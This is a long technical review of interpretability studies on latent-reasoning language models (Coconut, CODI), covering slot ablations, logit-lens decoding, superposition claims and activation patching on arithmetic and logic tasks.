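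In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared five Coconut slots with a written trace in larger models, of seven and eight billion parameters. They trained a linear probe to recognise a concept in the hidden states, such as whether an instruction is harmful. They then made the smallest change to a state that lowered the probe's estimate below a threshold, and had GPT-4o judge whether the output had changed as intended. With harmful instructions, the success rates for perturbing the written trace and the slots, respectively, were 50.0% and 5.0% on Llama 3, 57.9% and 0% on Llama 2, 11.9% and 9.6% on Qwen 2.5, and 11.9% and 0% on Falcon 3. In a second test, which tried to give the model a cheerful persona, changes to the written trace succeeded between 47% and 100% of the time, while changes to the slots hardly changed the rates from their starting values.

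In the blunter swap test, the model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, but is given the slots or the written trace from another question. Swapping the traces lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points and changed more than half of the answers on every model, while swapping the slots changed accuracy by between +0.9 and −3.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the slots are placeholders, but foreign slots changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. On Falcon 3, nearly a quarter of the answers changed while accuracy fell by 3.4 points, so many of the changes must have cancelled out or turned one wrong answer into another. Those slots had some influence, even if they weren't helping. The training also limits what the test can show. The models learned to use slots on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe's smaller models didn't need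 them. They were then tested on MMLU questions, which their slot training hadn't covered, so it would have been surprising to find the reasoning in the slots. A written trace on a multiple-choice question often states which option is right, so swapping traces can give the model a different answer to copy.

### The same weights, answering directly

Another way to measure what slots contribute is to compare the model with one that has none. In the CODI paper's comparison, Llama scored 55.6% on GSM8k with slots and 30.9% without. But the model without slots was trained only on questions and answers, while CODI also learned to write worked solutions, which could account for some of the difference.

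A three-mode model deals with this. One network learns to answer directly, through slots or after a written trace, and a marker after the prompt selects the mode. All three modes share the same weights and training. The method dates from December 2025, when a CODI model on Llama scored 36.7% directly, 41.6% through its slots and 42.1% after a written trace. Dilgren and Wiegreffe quote these results beside their own. The slots' gain over answering directly had shrunk from 24.7 points to 4.9.

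Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained twelve such models. On the logic datasets, the latent and direct scores were within 0.4 points of each other in every model. Shared training, which included written solutions, also improved the model's ability to answer without them. With Coconut on GPT-2, the direct mode scored 94.2% on ProsQA, compared with 76.0% for a model trained only to answer directly. The results on GSM8k-Aug were less consistent. The last column of the table gives the score of the corresponding latent model when trained only for the latent mode.

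| Model | Direct | Latent | Written | Latent, trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 41.3 | 33.1 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.2 | 42.2 |
| Coconut, Llama | 29.2 | 30.1 | 59.4 | 35.7 |
| CODI, Llama | 36.1 | 33.7 | 53.6 | 56.0 |

The earlier 4.9-point gain for CODI on Llama did not replicate, and the later result was a 2.4-point loss. Only CODI on GPT-2 gains clearly from its slots.

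The last column is a reason for caution about these comparisons. CODI on Llama scores 56.0% through its slots when trained on that mode alone, but 33.7% when trained on all three, so the three-mode network is a much worse latent reasoner than the model it stands in for. It may never have learned to use its slots well because it could use the direct mode instead. The single-mode CODI model does depend on its slots for arithmetic, since replacing their contents with average vectors lowers its accuracy by 25 points. The three-mode baseline is therefore good evidence that written solutions in training explain much of the published advantage, but weaker evidence about what any published model does with its slots.

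### When removing a slot changes nothing

Suppose that removing the third slot leaves Mia's answer at 12. Two different models would produce this result. In one, the answer position always adds the numbers in the prompt and never uses the slot. In the other, it takes the 7 from the slot when the slot is present, and adds 3 and 4 itself when the slot is removed. Aswal and colleagues point out that language models often contain several circuits for the same behaviour, and that a deletion test can't distinguish an unused circuit from one that another circuit can replace.

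The arithmetic results for CODI on GPT-2 look like a case of the second kind. Aswal and colleagues' model lost 16.2 points without slots but still scored 25.6%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's model lost 31.5 points and scored about 11% with average vectors in its slots. These are again different models, and average vectors may disrupt the computation in other ways. But if the two are comparable, putting the wrong content in the slots does more harm than removing them, which could not happen if the model ignored the slots. In that case, testing only by removal would understate how much the slots matter when they are present.

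Aswal and colleagues also looked for such influence on ProsQA, where removal had almost no effect. For each slot, they found the directions in which small changes to the vector most affect the loss, then scaled the vector's component along those directions. Setting the component to zero left accuracy intact. Multiplying it by a large factor changed the answers of Coconut and the pause-token model significantly more often than doing the same along random directions. They conclude that even if a model can solve a task without its slots, the slots may still contain directions that can steer it.

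This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scaling factors went up to 100. A vector scaled that far lies well outside anything the model produces. Aswal and colleagues suspect this happened in one result on Llama, where the pause-token model's answers changed only at the highest setting. In the same models, restoring clean states in the slots recovered almost none of the clean output on ProsQA. The slots probably can affect the answer there, but they seem to contribute very little in normal use. To distinguish an unused slot from a redundant one, an investigator has to leave it in place and give it a specific, conflicting value, such as an 8 where Mia's problem calls for a 7.

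### Bypass routes

Training rewards a correct answer however the model reaches it, so a model will tend to bypass the slots and work directly from the prompt where that is easier. It may do the required computation at the prompt positions, or it may use a shortcut that works only because of how the dataset was built.

PrOntoQA has a shortcut of this kind. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that every problem in it can be solved by moving, at each fork, to the category with the most onward links. The prompt also mentions that category most often, so a model could find it by counting words. They don't claim that models actually do this.

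Jin, Yang and Wang tested for shortcuts on ProsQA by changing a single link in each puzzle so that the correct answer switched from one candidate to the other. They built 405 such pairs and measured how often a model that solved the original switched to the new correct answer. The written-trace model did so 72.5% of the time, Coconut 16.6%, CODI 3.8% and a direct-answer model 0.3%. Coconut had the highest accuracy of the four on the unedited puzzles. At a late checkpoint, it got 96.8% right when an edit left the answer unchanged and 20.9% when the edit changed it, so editing alone does not explain its failures.

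The paper's main contribution is to follow this through training. Between epochs 11 and 20, while the curriculum was replacing the second and third written steps, Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but the rate at which it followed the edits fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Its answers also became less sensitive to noise in the slots. The final accuracy figure doesn't reveal either change. When Jin and colleagues made the reasoning fully latent later in training, responsiveness also fell later. Supervising the latent positions with the steps they replaced made the drop smaller.

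They also trained Coconut on two versions of the same GSM8k problems: an open-ended version, where the model had to produce the number, and a two-choice version, where it picked between the right number and a wrong one. As training went on, adding noise to the slots changed more of the open-ended answers and fewer of the two-choice answers. So the difference between arithmetic and logic may partly be a difference in answer format. ProsQA also offers only two candidates, and a model can often reject one without working out the other. Coconut did better than a written trace on the two-choice version, where it came to rely less on its slots, and worse on the open-ended version, where it came to rely on them more.

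The direct remedy is to close the route. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, trained five small models from scratch on an extended ProsQA, among them one that they call bottleneck-latent. It reads the prompt and computes six latent vectors, then loses access to the prompt and to all stored keys and values, and must answer from the six vectors alone. In the causal model of the slots, the prompt x disappears from the second equation:

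Y = g(H₁, …, H_T, ε)

The answer now depends on the slots by construction. Cheng and Zhang trained all five models on chains of three to six links and tested them on chains of seven to twelve. The bottleneck model did best, slightly ahead of a latent model that could still see the prompt. The written-trace model did worst, though it was nearly as good as the others on short chains.

The puzzles were meant to contain no superficial cues, but Cheng and Zhang found that their generator had inherited one from ProsQA. The correct candidate tends to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one. When they reversed this pattern and kept the right answer the same, accuracy changed a lot for the direct and pause-token models and much less for the two latent models. The cue might also help explain why Coconut's answers didn't follow Jin and colleagues' edits, since moving a link from the old answer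 to the new one makes the cue favor the old answer more. This is a conjecture, though, and the cue had little effect on Cheng and Zhang's own latent models.

Swapping latent states between matched puzzles also redirected the bottleneck model's answers more clearly than those of the latent model that kept its prompt. Both models were trained from scratch on the same data, so the difference is probably due to the bottleneck model's answer stage having no direct access to the prompt. However, both models have four layers and solve one kind of puzzle, whereas a general-purpose model would have to fit everything it needs from a long prompt into a few vectors. Blocking access to the prompt also doesn't force the model to reason in the slots. The six vectors could hold a compressed copy of the prompt while the answer stage does the reasoning, and only examining their contents can rule this out.

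## Reading a continuous-thought slot

Disturbing the slots lowers most slot models' accuracy on school arithmetic, so the slots are worth reading there. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore leave the logic puzzles out of their decoding experiments. They apply the logit lens to the last layer's output to list the tokens the model would have favoured at that position if it had been writing text.

### One problem, slot by slot

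In one of their test problems, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. Coconut on GPT-2 answers 70. The table lists the numbers from this solution that the lens ranks in the top three at each position. The table has seven rows because the marker before the six slots also has a vector.

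| Vector computed at | Numbers from the solution (rank) |
|---|---|
| Opening marker | 3 (second), 10 (third) |
| Slot 1 | 30 (first) |
| Slot 2 | none |
| Slot 3 | 5 (second), 8 (third) |
| Slot 4 | 40 (first) |
| Slot 5 | 30 (second) |
| Slot 6 | 70 (first) |

The table looks like a worked solution, with each pair of factors appearing one position before its product and the 30 appearing again just before the final sum. It omits the multiplication and addition signs because the lens rarely shows operators in these models. It also omits other high-ranked tokens, including formatting markers, the word "whereas" and numbers unrelated to the problem. Someone who already knows the solution will pick out the 30 and ignore the "whereas", so a single display like this is weak evidence.

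### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced inspection by eye with a backtracking search. The search starts from the last step of a known solution and checks that its result is among the ten highest-ranked tokens at the answer position. It then looks for that step's operands in the top ten at earlier positions, and repeats this for the steps that produced those operands, always requiring an operand to come before its result. It counts the solution as found only if every number appears.

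The search covered 1,194 test problems. Among those that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the search found the dataset's own solution in 54%. Most problems can be solved in more than one way, and a companion dataset supplies up to ten solutions for each. Accepting any of these solutions raised the rate to 65%. The rate reached 93% when the search also accepted operands from the question without requiring them to appear in a slot.

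That last allowance makes the test much easier. All four factors in Carmen's problem come from the question, so the search only has to find 30 and 40 before the 70. In the problem about Mia's books, the search would only need to find one 7 in the top ten at any earlier position. The 93% therefore means intermediate results nearly always appear in a workable order, while the 65% also covers the operands.

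The other three models, Coconut on Llama and CODI on both base models, seem to store results without operands. The search found a solution for 65% to 71% of their correct answers when it could use numbers from the question, but for only 8% to 17% when it could not.

The search covers ten tokens at each of several positions, so it has many chances to succeed by luck. To measure how often this happens, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took five solutions from other problems with the same number of steps and searched for those instead. At least one of the five turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. However, solutions to other problems mostly end in a different answer and use numbers that are not in the question. If the search applies its opening check to them unchanged, it will discard many of them before searching any slot. A stricter baseline would keep the answer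 and the question's numbers and change only the intermediate values.

The search also found a valid solution in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. In one of these, Bailey gets a $5 weekly allowance for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model has to find how much she started with. The correct solution is 5 × 8 = 40, then 100 − 40 = 60. The 40 appears in Coconut's slots, and 60 is among the candidates for the answer, but 140 ranks higher and the model answers 140. It apparently added the allowance instead of subtracting it. This helps diagnose the error, and it also shows that a correct solution can be readable in a model that is following a different one.

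Longer solutions are harder to find. For Coconut on GPT-2, the rate of finding them falls from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones, and for CODI on GPT-2 it falls from 85% to 20%. Liang and Pan found a similar pattern on a task that applies a polynomial repeatedly. To see when the correct intermediate value becomes readable, they tracked the probability that the logit lens gives it at each position, averaged over layers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise the results as showing that CODI's states contain the intermediate values when there are fewer than three steps, but that the middle ones are missing from longer chains, and the model computes the last step at the answer position.

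Some failures come from the search itself. In a problem about three people's crabs, the written solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. Coconut never shows the 76 and seems to add all three numbers at once. This is equally valid but isn't on the list of known solutions. In another problem, the model appears to represent 30% as "30", while the written solution has 30/100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that their rates are a lower bound on how interpretable these models are. That is fair for the strict version of the search, but the version that takes operands from the question can also count a solution as found when the slots contain only part of it.

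### Proposing a solution and checking it

Backtracking needs a known solution, which people investigating a real system often don't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, builds one from the slots. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at a slot as the result of a step and lists every way to reach it by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two or three numbers. These numbers can come from the question, from earlier results or from the top ten at a preceding position. The method then edits the question and checks which proposed step predicts how the number at the slot changes.

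Their worked example uses CODI on Llama. Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total number awarded is 10 times what the two have together. The highest-ranked number at the second slot is 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. Three edits to the question test the second of these:

| Edit to the question | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | 22 − 5 predicts | Slot shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
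| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

The three-number formula passes one of three tests, while 22 − 5 passes all three of its own tests, which change only the 22 and the 5. The method then verifies 22 + 17 = 39 at the fourth slot and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer. Finally, it works backwards from the answer to assemble the steps into a solution.

A fixed address is useful for this check, which compares the same slot before and after the edit. The comparison relies on the slot having the same function both times.

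For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found and verified a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% figure deserves the most weight, because the medals example shows a wrong formula passing the loosest test. The results also come from a favourable subset of 460 problems in which every number is different and fits in a single token. The method would have trouble distinguishing steps on tasks whose intermediate results are all "true" or "false".

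Solutions were verified less often when the model's answer was wrong, by up to 62 percentage points for Coconut on GPT-2. An investigator might therefore treat the lack of a verified solution as a sign that the answer may be wrong. That would work less well for Coconut on Llama, where the share of verified solutions was up to 49 percentage points lower than on GPT-2.

The medals example also shows that a verified solution may not give the order in which the model computed its answer. The highest-ranked number at the first slot is already 39, before 17 has appeared. The method skips 39 because it finds no way to combine the numbers available at that point to give it. The assembled solution puts 17 before 39 because a person would work them out in that order, but the model may have found the total as 22 + 22 − 5, without first working out Izzy's medals.

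Dilgren and Wiegreffe offer the solutions they recover as plausible hypotheses about how the model reached its answer, but do not claim that the model uses them. They compare a recovered solution to a written trace, which can help people notice misbehaviour even when it does not faithfully record the computation. Changing 22 to 23 in the question changes the number at the slot, but the answer position can also read the new number directly from the question. A slot could therefore follow the subtraction perfectly and pass every test while the model computed its answer without using the slot. Ruling this out requires changing the slot while leaving the question unchanged.

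### The claim of parallel search

The best-known reading of a slot concerns ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that can be solved by breadth-first search. This search visits every category one link from the starting point, then every category two links away, and so on. A written trace can only list categories one at a time, but Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a Coconut slot could hold several at once, so that six slots would search the network in parallel. Holding several candidates in one vector is usually called superposition.

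Their evidence came from interrupting the model. After k slots they ended the latent stretch, had the model continue with the word "Every", and calculated the probability that it would name each category next:

P(category) = Π P(tokenᵢ | context, "Every", earlier tokens of the name)

After one slot, the probability was spread over several categories. After two, more of it fell on categories that lead to the target. Hao and colleagues interpreted this as a search that explores several branches and then narrows them down.

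Dilgren and Wiegreffe offer another interpretation, that the word "Every" leads the model to continue a written solution, which the earlier stages of Coconut's curriculum trained it to do after any number of slots. The resulting probabilities describe what the model would write rather than what it needs in order to answer, even though they look like a search. Hao and colleagues also read the slots directly and found one leading category in the first latent vector, with a little probability on the second and third. In their own models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the leading category was the final answer. A model that had settled on its answer from the prompt would produce the same pattern.

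*Lapras* (2026), which introduces a latent-reasoning model for time series, applies the logit lens to six continuous thoughts from one example and converts their average entropy H into an effective number of candidates, 2^H. The result is about 22, which *Lapras* takes as a sign that each thought keeps several possible continuations open. But entropy measures only how widely the probability is spread. The 22 candidates could be different lines of reasoning or just near-synonyms and punctuation marks, and comparing one example with one written trace isn't enough to tell which.

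### Three ways of training, three results

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) looks for superposition in models with no latent training, in pretrained models fine-tuned to use slots, and in small models trained with slots from scratch.

The untrained case uses a method called Soft Thinking, which averages the embeddings (input vectors) of the most likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average back in instead of picking one token. Every 50 steps, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced the blended input with the single most likely token and compared the resulting hidden states with the originals. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, their average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The replacement changed little because the blends had an average entropy of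 only 0.18 nats, equivalent to about 1.2 equally likely tokens. When more than one token had substantial probability, the candidates were mostly prepositions or punctuation marks.

Another test blended tokens with equal weights, so that there was real uncertainty to preserve. The last layers of a pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter model collapsed these blends to nearly a single token, however many tokens went in, but the same network with random weights did not. This suggests that pretraining causes the collapse, since predicting the next token rewards a model for settling on one.

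The fine-tuned case used Coconut trained on GPT-2. The categories in each ProsQA puzzle were sorted into four groups: the correct next step, its wrong neighbours, the final answer and everything else. In Coconut, the final answer ranked highest from the beginning, whereas in a model with a written trace, the correct next step ranked highest at first and the final answer did so only at the end. Removing the slots reduced accuracy only slightly, as in other experiments on this task. Only 17 of 500 test puzzles were solved with the slots but not without them. In those puzzles, the answer did not dominate the slots, so the latent steps may have helped.

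Only the shallow models trained from scratch behaved roughly as Hao and colleagues had proposed. These models gave the most probability to the correct next step and a substantial share to its wrong neighbours, and both probabilities shifted as the reasoning advanced. Their accuracy also depended on the slots. The from-scratch models described below worked on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols.

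| Model | Accuracy with slots (%) | Without slots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned, 12 layers | 99.0 | 96.6 |
| From scratch, 2 layers | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| From scratch, 4 layers | 96.2 | 16.0 |
| From scratch, 8 layers | 80.7 | 62.8 |
| From scratch, 12 layers | 61.6 | 63.0 |

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that a model with enough layers learns a shortcut that doesn't need the slots. But the deeper models were also much less accurate. The 12-layer model got only 61.6% right, so it had not learned an easier way to reach the same result, and it may just have trained badly.

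The two-layer result agrees with *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), in which Hanlin Zhu, Hao and colleagues showed mathematically how a two-layer model could store in each slot the average of all categories reachable so far. They also found signs of this in a model they trained. So superposition can occur, and in a very small model it occurs alongside real dependence on the slots. Whether the less likely candidates matter remains untested. Removing the slots removes the correct next step as well as the alternatives, so the drop to 13.8% would also occur if the model used only the leading candidate and the rest were leftover uncertainty. An investigator could check this by deleting only the wrong neighbours from a slot.

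### The same patterns without recurrence

If feeding states back produces a pattern, a model that feeds nothing back should lack it. Aswal and colleagues tested this by repeating the "Every" measurement on hundreds of ProsQA puzzles with the pause-token control, whose slots receive fixed learned tokens. In Coconut on GPT-2, the probability of the correct category rose and the entropy fell with more slots, as Hao and colleagues had described. The pause-token model showed the same pattern, and on Llama its pattern was arguably clearer than Coconut's.

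The model trained with the perturbed curriculum still feeds its states back, but on GPT-2 its pattern was reversed, with probability starting high and declining with depth. The pattern thus seems to follow the curriculum. This is plausible because at stage k the model sees k slots and learns to write step k + 1, which is very close to what the probe measures. Training should therefore produce a steady advance through the network whether or not the model searches. Aswal and colleagues also found that nearly all of the probability on candidates belonged to those leading to the target, so there was little sign that the model kept rival branches open.

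Aswal and colleagues applied the same controls to arithmetic. Shen and colleagues had reported that CODI's slots contain intermediate results, which suggested that the model uses them as a scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues measured how often a decoded token matched any intermediate value in the written solution, and on GPT-2 the pause-token model scored higher than CODI overall. They also checked whether slot t matched step t, and agreement fell sharply at later steps in every model. CODI on GPT-2 tends to alternate between a number and a formatting token, which could look like alternate storing and computing. But a similar alternation appeared in a model that had only learned to write its solutions and was given slots just for the test. An untrained-on-the-task GPT-2 showed almost nothing, so the numbers were not an artifact of the lens.

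A pause position can attend to the question and process that information through every layer, so it may be able to work out 10 × 3. Finding a 30 there shows that a model can produce readable intermediate values without feedback. This weakens the case for treating such values as a sign of latent reasoning, but both models may still use them in the calculation. The pause-token results also don't contradict the 93% from backtracking, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe did not run their search on a pause-token model and its score is unknown.

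The perturbed-curriculum model on Llama is a harder case for any readout. It had the highest arithmetic accuracy of the slot models in that comparison, but the logit lens recovered fewer intermediate values from it than from an untrained Llama. Ranking these models by how readable their slots were would have put one of the best at the bottom. Removing its slots made little difference, so it may have done most of its reasoning elsewhere.

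*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* takes the opposite view, calling latent vectors "faithful, compressed encodings" of the reasoning. It averages small groups of neighbouring slots, matches each group to a written step, and compares the averages with the hidden states of an equivalent model that writes out its solution. The two sets have similar overall geometry, and a linear map can recover the written steps from the slots. But both models read the same question, so their hidden states will have a good deal in common before either starts to reason. The similarity scores would support the word "faithful" only if they were clearly higher than those of a pause-token model.

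### Controls for a readout

Each experiment above allows a different mistake, so an investigator who finds a 7 in Mia's third slot needs several checks before calling it a step in the model's reasoning.

| Alternative explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| With enough tokens on the list, some number will fit | Search for false solutions that keep the question's numbers and the answer |
| Any language model given these numbers would show it | Force slots on the untrained base model and read them the same way |
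| Fine-tuning or the extra positions produced it, not the feedback | Read a pause-token model with the same curriculum |
| The slot shows the final answer, not a step | Use problems where the two differ, and check when each appears |
| The 7 came from different arithmetic | Edit numbers that only the rival formulas use |
| The model computes the answer elsewhere | Change the slot and leave the prompt alone |

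An investigator can do all but the last check by reading alone. These checks are also useful before an intervention, because they show which slot to change and what new value to expect. How many are necessary depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to predict which answers are wrong doesn't need the pause-token model, provided the reading predicts errors on new problems, but that control is the most important check for a claim that feeding states back causes the model to search.

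Even a reading that passes every check might not generalise to other latent reasoners, which are probably harder to read than Coconut and CODI. Both learn to write solutions with the same weights that fill their slots, so their hidden states may already favour the numbers that a written solution would contain. Dilgren and Wiegreffe raise this possibility and warn that the logit lens may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, with less influence from natural language.

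Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, rely on written solutions even more directly. They compress each solution into eight vectors, train a model to generate these vectors from the question, and use a separate decoder to turn them back into text. In one version, the decoded solutions reached the right answer on 53.2% of GSM8k problems, while the model's own answers from the same vectors were right on 47.1%. The decoder can turn slightly faulty vectors into a well-formed solution, so a fluent reading may make the vectors look better than they are. To find out how much written solutions contribute to making slots readable, someone would have to train a slot model on questions and answers alone, get it to depend on its slots, and then try to read them.

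## Patching a continuous-thought slot

An investigator can test whether Mia's answer depends on the 7 in the third slot by replacing the 7 with an 8, keeping the question the same, and checking whether the model answers 13. That answer would be much better evidence than some other wrong number, which might only mean that the patch disturbed the computation.

### What to overwrite, and with what

The replacement comes from a donor run, in which the same model solves a different problem. The narrowest patch replaces only the slot's input, the fed-back vector. The slot's layers then process the new vector, but they can still attend to the 3 and the 4 in the prompt and may partly rebuild the 7. Patching the residual stream at every layer of that position prevents this, because nothing computed from Mia's prompt remains there. However, it also copies in whatever else the donor run stored there,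 such as its other numbers. Patching a single layer is a middle option and helps locate where in the network the value appears.

Overwriting the vector from the top of the last slot cannot change the answer, because the program follows that slot with an end marker and never feeds the vector into another slot. The last slot can affect the answer only through the keys and values that its layers compute.

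Patching a single slot can show where a value is, but the model may hold copies of it in other slots. Patching all the slots replaces every copy but doesn't show which slot mattered. The model also computes each slot from the ones before it, so in a model with six slots, a patch at slot 1 carries through to the other five, while a patch at slot 6 changes only that slot. Early slots will therefore tend to look more important even if the model stores the same value in all six.

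The choice of donor matters as much as the choice of site. A donor with the same intermediate value, such as 2 + 5 + 9, should leave Mia's answer at 12 if the slot carries only the 7. If the answer changes anyway, either the slot carries something else or the foreign vector has disrupted the model's computation. A donor with a different value should change the answer, and a random vector shows how often answers change when the replacement carries no relevant information. Averaging the vectors from many donors that share a value cancels most of the information about their other numbers and wording.

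### Moving an answer to a predicted value

The clearest example is the three-mode CODI model from December 2025, which could answer directly, through its slots or after a written trace. Its researchers wrote 20 templates for word problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then each member recruits 2 additional people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed the 8 in the third latent vector and the 16 in the fifth, and such intermediate values were readable even in problems the model got wrong. The final answer was not readable in any of the vectors. The researchers attributed this to the solutions in the training data, which stop before the last step.

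This model produces seven vectors, one at the opening marker and one at each of the six slots. If the count starts at the marker, the third and fifth vectors come from slots 2 and 4. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who also used CODI on Llama, read the 17 and the 39 in their medals problem from the same two slots.

In the first patching test, the researchers replaced one vector at a time with an average over other prompts. Donors with the same intermediate values left accuracy unchanged. Donors with different values lowered it notably at the third and fifth vectors and had no effect at the others. Even random vectors did no harm in the last two positions, which suggests that the model has what it needs once the second value is in place. (If one of those two is the vector from the last slot, it could not have affected the answer anyway.)

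A drop in accuracy shows that the model lost the right value, but not that it used the wrong one, so the second test checked for a specific wrong answer. The researchers built an average vector for each possible second value and wrote it over the fifth vector. For example, if the team problem receives the vector for 20, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28. The model almost never gave the predicted answer without a patch. It gave that answer significantly more often with the patch, and much more often than with a random vector. Vectors taken from other templates also worked, so a value from one story can be used in another.

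Most answers still did not change to the predicted value. The researchers point out that they changed only one vector, while the prompt still contained the original numbers. The model can also do part of the work without its slots, since they found signs of both the intermediate values and the final answer at the prompt positions. When the prompt implies 24 and the slot implies 28, the model can draw on either for its answer. The slots had also raised this model's GSM8k score by only about five points.

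A third test removed the conflict by averaging the prompt's activations, for each template, over 50 versions with different numbers. This kept the form of the problem but blurred the 3, the 5 and the 2. The model then almost never answered correctly. Putting back the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with a baseline of 55%. Average vectors from other prompts with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but vectors with different values did not restore any accuracy. So the vectors' useful content was mainly the two intermediate values.

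The gap between 20% and 55% is harder to explain. In the team problem, the last step needs only the 8 and the 16, but in a problem like Mia's it needs a number from the prompt. If some of the templates are like Mia's, no latent vector could have restored them fully. The answer position also still attends to the averaged prompt, which is unlike any real one.

All 20 templates require exactly two intermediate values, which makes it easy for each value to have a regular position. That position may not carry over to another model trained in the same way, so investigators should expect to search for it again in each model. In the logit-lens results of Aswal and colleagues, CODI on the same Llama base model shows the most intermediate values at the opening marker, slot 3 and slot 6, and almost none at slot 2. The comparison is loose because their problems come from GSM8k and vary in length.

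### A task with known intermediate values

Word problems allow several correct solutions, which makes it hard to say what a slot ought to hold. Liang and Pan avoid this with a chain of multiplications in which every step depends on the one before:

s₁ = x₁

sₜ = (sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1) mod 50

"Mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value s₂ is 55 mod 50 = 5, and the answer s₃ is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. Liang and Pan call this a two-hop problem. Their main model is a three-layer version of CODI with six slots.

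They corrupted one input at a time by doubling it. Changing the 9 to 18, for example, changes the intermediate value to 9 and the answer to 37. They then inserted states from the original run and measured how much accuracy returned. Patching the opening marker after the second layer restored all of it. Patching slot 1 restored around 80% and slot 2 around 70%, while patching later slots restored nothing. Yet a linear probe could read the intermediate value at all six slots with nearly 100% accuracy.

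If the last input changes instead, from 4 to 8, the correct answer becomes 41. Patching the slots then recovered 0%, while patching the answer position after the second layer recovered 100%. The last input goes directly from the prompt to the answer position, bypassing the slots. The answer position combines the 5 from the slots with the 4 from the prompt.

Two further experiments complicate the finding that only early slots matter. In the first, Liang and Pan paired problems that had the same last input but different intermediate values, and replaced the state at a single position in one problem with the state from the other. In the second, they stopped the answer position from attending to the slots and both markers, which reduced accuracy to 3.8%, and then unblocked one position at a time. All figures are percentages, and a dash means they give no figure.

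| Position | Swap changes the answer | Answer becomes the donor's | Accuracy with only this position unblocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 98.7 | 90.1 | 4.9 |
| Slot 1 | 97.5 | 80.1 | 87 |
| Slot 2 | 91.0 | 71.5 | 97 |
| Slot 3 | about half | – | 94 |
| Slot 4 | – | – | 80 |
| Slot 5 | – | 0.5 | 47 |
| Slot 6 | – | 0 | 28 |
| End marker | – | 0 | 4 |

A swap at the opening marker nearly always changes the answer, but the answer position can do almost nothing with the marker alone. The model apparently forms the intermediate value at the marker and passes it to the slots, where the answer position reads it. Slot 3 alone is enough for 94% accuracy, but swapping it changes only about half of the answers, presumably because slots 1 and 2 still hold the original value. A single patch therefore understates how usable slot 3's copy is. Liang and Pan conclude that the relevant computation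 happens early. That fits the table, but patching an early slot has more effect partly because it also overwrites the later copies.

Slot 6 is a better example of a readable value that hardly matters. A probe can decode the value from the slot, but swapping it has no effect, and accuracy is only 28% when the answer position can read nothing else.

### Longer chains

With three hops, most of the models that Liang and Pan trained formed both intermediate values, but some formed only the second. With four or more hops, including at 31, only the last intermediate value and sometimes the one before it could be read reliably. Varying the number of slots from 1 to 20 made little difference. Patching could restore some accuracy after a change to an early input, though generally less than after a change to a late one. In a long chain, an investigator can therefore overwrite the last intermediate value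 but has no known place to find most earlier ones.

Liang and Pan attribute this to the task, which lets the model discard information about earlier states. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, each reached from ten different earlier states, and the rest of the calculation doesn't depend on which of the ten it was. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information in this way. A long chain almost always has one of them near the end, so the model needs only a rough summary of what came before.

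With a prime modulus, every multiplication is reversible and the answer depends on every earlier step. On chains of up to 31 hops, CODI's accuracy was between 8% and 9% for the moduli 41, 43 and 47, compared with 44% for modulus 50 and 91% for modulus 48. With these primes, the last intermediate value could also no longer be read from the slots. Accuracy was 20% for modulus 49, which fits the explanation well because 49 isn't prime but only 6 of its 48 multipliers lose information.

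The results for prime moduli provide little evidence about how a working model reasons, because the model got more than 90% of those problems wrong and had hardly learned the task. They do suggest a limit on what CODI can learn with a few slots, since a model of the same size with a written trace reached 100% accuracy for modulus 41 and 91% for 47, though only 29% for 43.

To test whether this was specific to modular arithmetic, Liang and Pan replaced the multiplications with a fixed set of random functions on 50 states and varied the share that were reversible. When all the functions were reversible, the last intermediate value again disappeared from the slots on long chains. When some were not, the model formed every intermediate value on four-hop chains, one hop more than it usually managed with multiplication. So whether the model skips steps depends on the task as well as on the number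 of hops.

### Uneven influence across slots

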